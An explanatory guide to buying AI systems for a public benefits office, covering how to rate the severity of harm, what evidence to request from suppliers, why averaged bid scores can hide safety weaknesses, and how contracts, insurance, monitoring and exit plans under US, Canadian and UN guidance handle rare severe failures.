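A benefits office could use the same language model to draft letters, to flag claims for a clerk or to stop payments by itself. A clerk can correct a bad draft in a minute, but a family could lose its home if the system wrongly stops a payment. Because severity depends on the use, the office has to rate the harm that each use could cause. ForHumanity is a charity that writes audit criteria for AI, algorithmic and autonomous (AAA) systems. Its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement* advises buyers to settle a system's purpose, context and expected riskiness before they ask for bids.

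The US government gives its agencies similar instructions. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) tells them to bring together staff with different expertise, list the potential risks and identify the uses they can reasonably foresee. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run. Foreseeable uses matter because an agency may buy a system to sort mail and later use it to sort people suspected of fraud.

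The office should write down the worst outcomes it would accept before it sees any bids. Otherwise it may be tempted to set limits that the cheapest bid can meet.

The office can also make a severe outcome less likely by letting the system only propose stopping a payment and having a clerk decide. Suppose the system would make 5,000 such proposals a year, 200 of them wrong. If a clerk spends 15 minutes on each proposal and catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, the office prevents 180 wrongly stopped payments for 1,250 hours of work, or about seven hours each. Seven hours of work is a small burden compared with an eviction. But clerks will catch fewer mistakes if they get used to approving whatever the system proposes, so the office should test them with proposals it knows to be wrong.

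### When not to buy

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the UN Human Rights Council's Working Group on business and human rights, applies the UN's Guiding Principles to states and companies that buy AI systems without developing them. The Working Group asks businesses to focus on the severity of harm, judged, as in the principles, by its gravity, scope and irremediability.

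Its recommendations to states include:

- prohibiting AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights standards
- checking for harm to human rights throughout a system's life, and requiring others to do so
- publishing which systems they buy and use
- telling people before a system is used on them and when it affects their rights
- making businesses and public authorities, instead of the people harmed, carry the burden of proof

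Businesses should find out which AI systems they already use, make human rights checks a condition of their tenders and give people a way to complain. They should also work together, since many of them buy from the same few developers and one customer may have too little influence to get a fault fixed.

The Working Group says some systems are fundamentally incompatible with human rights, and that some automated decisions are undesirable even with human oversight. It wants countries to agree on prohibited uses, including mass surveillance, predictive policing, social scoring and real-time remote facial recognition. It considers the EU's AI Act too weak here because the required fundamental rights assessment has no clearly defined point at which a buyer must stop.

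Most buyers need help with less extreme cases. A system for checking benefit claims isn't on the list of prohibited uses. If it wrongly stopped 200 payments a year, the report has no test for whether it "cannot comply" or only needs repair. A buyer could adopt its own rule, such as refusing any system whose worst credible outcome is irreversible unless someone can show that a safeguard would usually prevent it. The rule should be stricter for public services because, as the Working Group points out, people usually can't switch to another provider.

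In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells argues more broadly that governments and companies are accumulating AI systems that nobody has checked for the relevant risks, and that they should slow down until better safeguards exist. This is persuasive for systems that stop payments or rank suspects, but less so for a tool that helps clear a backlog of unpaid claims, because families also suffer if the office delays buying it. A buyer should compare the worst outcomes of buying with the worst outcomes of carrying on as before.

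### Severity in American and Canadian rules

In the United States, federal agencies first decide whether a use of AI is "high-impact". Vought repeats the definition from a companion memo on how agencies use AI. A use qualifies if the system's output is the primary basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as:

- civil rights or privacy
- access to housing, credit, jobs or government services
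- human life and well-being
- critical infrastructure

Some uses are presumed to qualify, including diagnosing and treating patients, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*.

The companion memo sets minimum practices for high-impact uses. Agencies must test the system before deploying it, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. They had a year to document these practices, unless an agency's chief AI officer waived a requirement and published the waiver. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that people affected by a decision must have a remedy or an appeal. If an agency can't reduce the risks properly, OMB requires it to stop using the system.

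This rule sorts systems into two categories without requiring agencies to score how severe or likely a harm would be, so a system that could delay a grant and one that could cost lives may both be "high-impact". The classification also depends on how agencies interpret "primary basis". The US Office of Personnel Management said in August that tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But if staff nearly always follow the tool's advice, an applicant it wrongly marks down still loses the job. Agencies can also misapply the definition. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to classify its high-impact uses better.

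Canada does use a score. Federal departments must complete an online questionnaire for systems that make or support administrative decisions, whether they buy or build them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total.

| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
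| Type of decision | 8 |
| Impact | 52 |
| Data | 55 |

The impact questions cover effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment, including how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. The total score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels. Level I runs up to 25 per cent, Level II to 50, Level III to 75 and Level IV to 100. Higher levels require more safeguards, such as stricter peer review and more human involvement.

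Severity therefore counts, but other things can dilute it. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score

52 / 169 = 31 per cent

which is Level II, or "moderate impact". No real system would score zero in every other area. Still, even the gravest, longest-lasting and least reversible effects can't put a system at Level III without about 35 points from other questions, such as those about its data.

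Safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for consultation and risk reduction, it deducts 15 per cent from the system's risk score. A system with 90 points would drop from 53 to 45 per cent, which would move it from Level III to Level II. The safeguards may well make a failure less likely, but wide consultation would not reduce the harm to a family that lost its home.

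The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department loses points for not knowing. But for questions about risk, a department can get a lower impact level by knowing less about its own system.

The level affects whether a system needs peer review. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a risk score of 30, or about 18 per cent of the current maximum, to a workload system that prioritises active claims. That score put the system at Level I, which requires no peer review.

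| | Severity | Likelihood | Category of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Working Group | Names three factors but gives no score | No score | Lists uses to prohibit |
| US federal memos | Asks whether the effect is significant | No score | Sorts uses into high-impact and other |
| Canada's assessment | Scores impact, including duration and reversibility, within a larger total | No separate score | Scores the type of decision |

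None of these rules scores likelihood separately. To weigh likelihood together with severity, as the OECD advises, a buyer that follows the rules would still have to estimate how often each grave harm would happen.

### Evidence to request from suppliers

Buyers have to get most of the information for that estimate from suppliers. They should ask every supplier for the same evidence, covering the same period and using the same definitions. A question such as "How many incidents have you had?" is likely to get a short and useless answer.

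| Evidence | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Incidents by severity | The number at each level, what happened in the worst ones, and how many people each affected |
| Exposure | The number of decisions, customers and months of use behind those figures, for each major version |
| Near misses | How many there were, what stopped each one, and whether that safeguard will exist in the buyer's office |
| Time to detection | The typical and longest times from the first error to its discovery, and from discovery to repair |
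| Reversibility | How many people the supplier and its customers fully restored to their earlier position, and how long it took |
| Remedies | What the supplier or its customers paid, to how many people, and how many claims they rejected |
| Independent tests | Who ran them and who paid, which version they tested, what they left out, and the full results |

Time to detection can matter more than the error rate. Suppose a faulty update causes one system to wrongly stop payments to 50 families a week, and the supplier notices after two weeks. Another system wrongly stops payments to ten more families each week, but nobody notices for 30 weeks. The first fault harms 100 families and the second harms 300, many of whom will have gone without payments for months.

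Remedies are hard to interpret on their own. A supplier that has paid nothing may have harmed nobody, or it may have rejected every claim. Buyers can better distinguish these cases if they ask for the number of claims as well as the payments.

The buyer should also run its own tests, with the methods auditors use to look for rare failures. Vought tells agencies to test the systems on offer wherever feasible. Agencies' independent evaluations during the contract must use data that closely resembles real use, and the supplier should not have access to that data. A supplier that knew the test cases could prepare its system for them without fixing other faults.

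Many buyers can't do this well. The UN Human Rights Council's Working Group found that purchasing staff have little time to question suppliers' claims, and that suppliers usually know far more about the technology. Several small cities could share the cost of testing one system if they plan to use it in similar ways.

### When a supplier reports few incidents

A short list of incidents can mean that a system is safe, that few people use it, or that nobody is looking for its mistakes.

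| | Supplier E | Supplier F |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly stopped payments reported | 5 | 40 |
| Claims checked | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reported errors per 10,000 claims | 1 | 0.4 |
| Share of errors the supplier finds | 10% | 80% |
| Estimated errors per 10,000 claims | 10 | 0.5 |

Supplier E reported an eighth as many errors as Supplier F, but its system makes about 20 times as many per claim.

A buyer can estimate the share of errors a supplier's monitoring catches by adding known mistakes to a test. If the monitoring catches 40 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 67 to 89 per cent. The planted mistakes should resemble those that would do serious harm, because monitoring that catches every misspelt name may still overlook a false accusation of fraud.

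The way buyers score bids can make poor reporting worse. Suppose a supplier would make $2 million from a contract, and an honest list of incidents would lower its chance of winning from 50 to 30 per cent. Honesty would then cost it $400,000 on average. If the buyer would discover a false list only one time in ten, the penalty for lying would have to exceed $4 million for honesty to be more profitable. Few buyers could impose such a penalty, so it is more practical to reduce what suppliers lose by being honest.

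American pilots, for example, can report safety problems confidentially to a system NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

A buyer could promise not to deduct points just because a supplier disclosed a near miss and fixed the cause. It could give points for complete records and quick detection, and deduct the most from suppliers that hid an incident or left a known fault in place. If a supplier gives no figures, the buyer should assume a wide range of possible error rates instead of a rate of zero.

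A buyer can give a supplier credit for reporting incidents, but it shouldn't award a contract as a reward for honesty. If a supplier discloses that its system caused three wrongful evictions last month and may cause more, the buyer has to treat the disclosure as good evidence of a serious danger. The buyer can score the reporting and the danger separately so that neither cancels out the other.

### Why an average can hide a disqualifying weakness

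Buyers often score each bid on several criteria and choose the one with the highest average. Here is the result for two suppliers when all four criteria count equally.

| Criterion | Supplier X | Supplier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 6 |
| Cost | 9 | 6 |
| Ease of use | 9 | 6 |
| Control of severe harm | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 7 | 6.25 |

X wins, although it has hardly any control over severe harm. An average lets a point gained on one criterion make up for a point lost on another, so X's low price and convenient screens offset the danger to claimants in its score. Most of the people who benefit from the low price are not the ones who would lose their homes.

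Giving the last criterion more weight doesn't fully solve this. If its weight is w and the other criteria share the rest equally, X scores 9 − 8w and Y scores 6 + w, so Y wins only when w is more than one-third. But at that weight, when two suppliers both control severe harm well, a slight difference in their scores on this criterion could outweigh a large difference in accuracy or cost.

A minimum standard works better. If the buyer requires a score of at least 5 for control of severe harm, it excludes supplier X and can then compare the remaining suppliers by their averages. The buyer should define that score so that suppliers can meet it and testers can check it. For example, a 5 might require that clerks or software stop at least nine out of ten wrongful decisions before a payment ends.

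Because scores contain mistakes, a minimum score can exclude systems that deserve to pass and admit systems that don't. Suppose the minimum is 5, and assessors' scores typically differ from the score a system deserves by about 1.5 points, following the usual bell curve. The buyer would then wrongly exclude a system that deserves a 6 about 25 per cent of the time, and wrongly accept a system that deserves a 4 equally often. Averaging four assessors' scores would reduce both figures to about 9 per cent if the assessors made independent mistakes, but their mistakes would not be independent if they all relied on the same misleading sales document.

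Weak evidence also counts against new suppliers. A buyer that requires several hundred system-years without a severe failure will favour established companies even if a new company's design is safer. The buyer should find out why X got a 1. If tests showed that the system harms people and has no safeguard to prevent this, the buyer should reject X. If X couldn't provide test results, the buyer could pay for a test before deciding, especially if the system would get money to families weeks earlier.

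The buyer could also run a limited trial in which a clerk checks every refusal. Even if a trial of 10,000 claims produces no wrongly stopped payments, the rule of three still allows a rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would be 300 wrongly stopped payments a year in an office that handles a million claims annually.

A recent dispute in the United States shows how a minimum requirement can exclude more than the buyer intends. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, drafted a standard contract clause for AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected that the draft might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version exempts some open-source components from the rules on foreign control that suppliers must pass on to their subcontractors. It also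 exempts models whose code, data and parameters are all public, but not those that publish only their parameters. The suppliers had a commercial interest in the change, but their objection could still be valid, and the GSA was able to consider it because it had published the draft before using it.

### Notification and the right to stop

A contract should require the vendor to report more serious harms faster. The benefits office could ask for a call within 24 hours about any fault that might stop people's income, and a monthly list of minor errors. The office should also ask to be told about near misses, since a fault that clerks caught at one customer may go unnoticed at another.

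The GSA's final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, contains several duties of this kind. It covers government contracts for language models or products built on them. A supplier must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens safeguards or makes outputs less truthful (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can run its own tests and suspend use at any time. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that suppliers have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, and that the clause overrides conflicting terms in suppliers' standard agreements.

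Seven days may be too long for a system that acts quickly. An office with a million claims a year handles about 19,000 a week, and the new version could decide all of them before the office knew that the version's safeguards were weaker. The buyer of such a system should require notice before the change. Vought advises agencies to consider asking for advance notice of new features, and encourages them to require suppliers to restore an earlier version if a new one fails to meet performance standards.

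### Who pays for a rare large loss

Contracts and insurance also determine who pays after a severe failure. A liability cap limits what a supplier has to pay its customer, often to about a year's fees. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain claims that other people bring against the customer.

Suppose the buyer pays a supplier $500,000 a year, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at that amount. The buyer also has insurance that pays up to $10 million. The system then has a failure that costs $40 million, like Supplier B's in the earlier comparison.

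| Who bears the loss | Insurance covers AI | Insurance excludes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Buyer's insurer | $10 million | None |
| Buyer and the people harmed | $29.5 million | $39.5 million |

The supplier pays just over 1 per cent of the loss. If such a failure happens in 2 per cent of years, the uninsured buyer and the people harmed bear an expected loss of $790,000 a year above the cap, which is more than the buyer pays for the system. A buyer should add that amount to the bid when comparing prices.

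The GSA's clause includes a narrower cap. Will reports that if the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25 per cent of the order's value. On a $2 million order, that limit is $500,000, so if removing the system cost $900,000, the agency would have to pay the other $400,000. This cap doesn't limit compensation for harm to the public, but it shows that even a very large buyer may bear much of the cost of leaving a supplier that has failed.

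Suppliers have good arguments for capping their liability. They often can't control how a customer uses a system, and a small company couldn't pay $40 million anyway. Demanding unlimited liability may drive out small suppliers without protecting anyone. A compromise is to keep a low cap for ordinary faults and set a much higher one for severe harm that the supplier could have prevented, such as harm from a fault it knew about and didn't disclose. The buyer should also ask for proof that the supplier could pay up to the higher cap.

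Indemnities have similar limits. Many cover only certain kinds of claim, such as copyright infringement, and may also be capped. They also pay only if someone makes a claim. A family that never learns why its payments stopped won't sue the office, so the indemnity won't cover its loss.

Buyers can't assume that their existing insurance covers AI. Since January 2026, standard wordings from Verisk, which drafts policy terms that many American insurers use, have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers, including the company that Trout works for, sell cover specifically for AI. Buyers should check both their own policy and the supplier's for exclusions and payment limits.

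A buyer should also ask whether the limit on the supplier's insurance applies to each customer or to all of them together. If one faulty model harms 100 customers and the policy pays $10 million in total, customers get an average of $100,000 each. A policy that looks generous in a bid may therefore cover very little of each customer's loss when one failure harms many customers at once, which is the kind of failure buyers have most reason to fear.

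These arrangements divide money between organisations, but families harmed by a false accusation are not parties to the contract, so compensation paid to the office may never reach them. Money also can't undo every harm. The contract should therefore set out practical remedies as well as compensation. For example, the supplier might have to find everyone affected within two days, while the office restores their payments immediately and investigates afterwards.

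### Monitoring, renewal and exit

Once the system is in use, the office can collect better evidence than any supplier gave it. It should record incidents by severity, along with the number of claims, and have clerks check a random sample of decisions. US agencies' contracts must let them evaluate a system regularly, and Vought suggests doing so every three or six months. For severe harm, the office also needs triggers for acting before the next review. One confirmed case of the system stopping the wrong person's payments might justify suspending that function, while a small rise in late letters would only lead to an investigation.

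A right to suspend the system is little use if the office can't work without it. Suppose the system handles 19,000 claims a week and the remaining clerks can handle 4,000. If the office switches the system off, 15,000 families a week join a queue, and some may miss their rent. The office could instead let the system keep approving claims but stop it from refusing any. This might lead to some overpayments, but those are usually easier to put right than evictions. The office should test this arrangement in advance.

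A buyer can also stop using a system more easily if it has planned for this. In 2022, the Danish data protection authority suspended the use of Google's Chromebooks and Workspace software in the municipality of Helsingør, which had bought them for all its primary schools. The UN Human Rights Council's Working Group says the authority did so because of an unmitigated risk that personal data would go to Google. By then, the schools already depended on the products. Vought tells agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one supplier, for example with the right to move their data elsewhere. He also recommends that they decide in advance what would make them retire a system.

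The office should treat renewal as a new decision and check whether the system has new uses, a new underlying model or more vulnerable users than before. Near misses and minor incidents during the contract may also show which safeguards the office has been relying on. Since the end of September 2025, US agencies have had to apply Vought's rules when they extend an existing contract.

If the office leaves its supplier, it should keep the records of past decisions, so that claimants don't have to search for old payslips as Robodebt's victims did. A claimant who finds a mistake after the supplier has gone will need the data the system used, the version that made the decision and the name of an official who can correct it.
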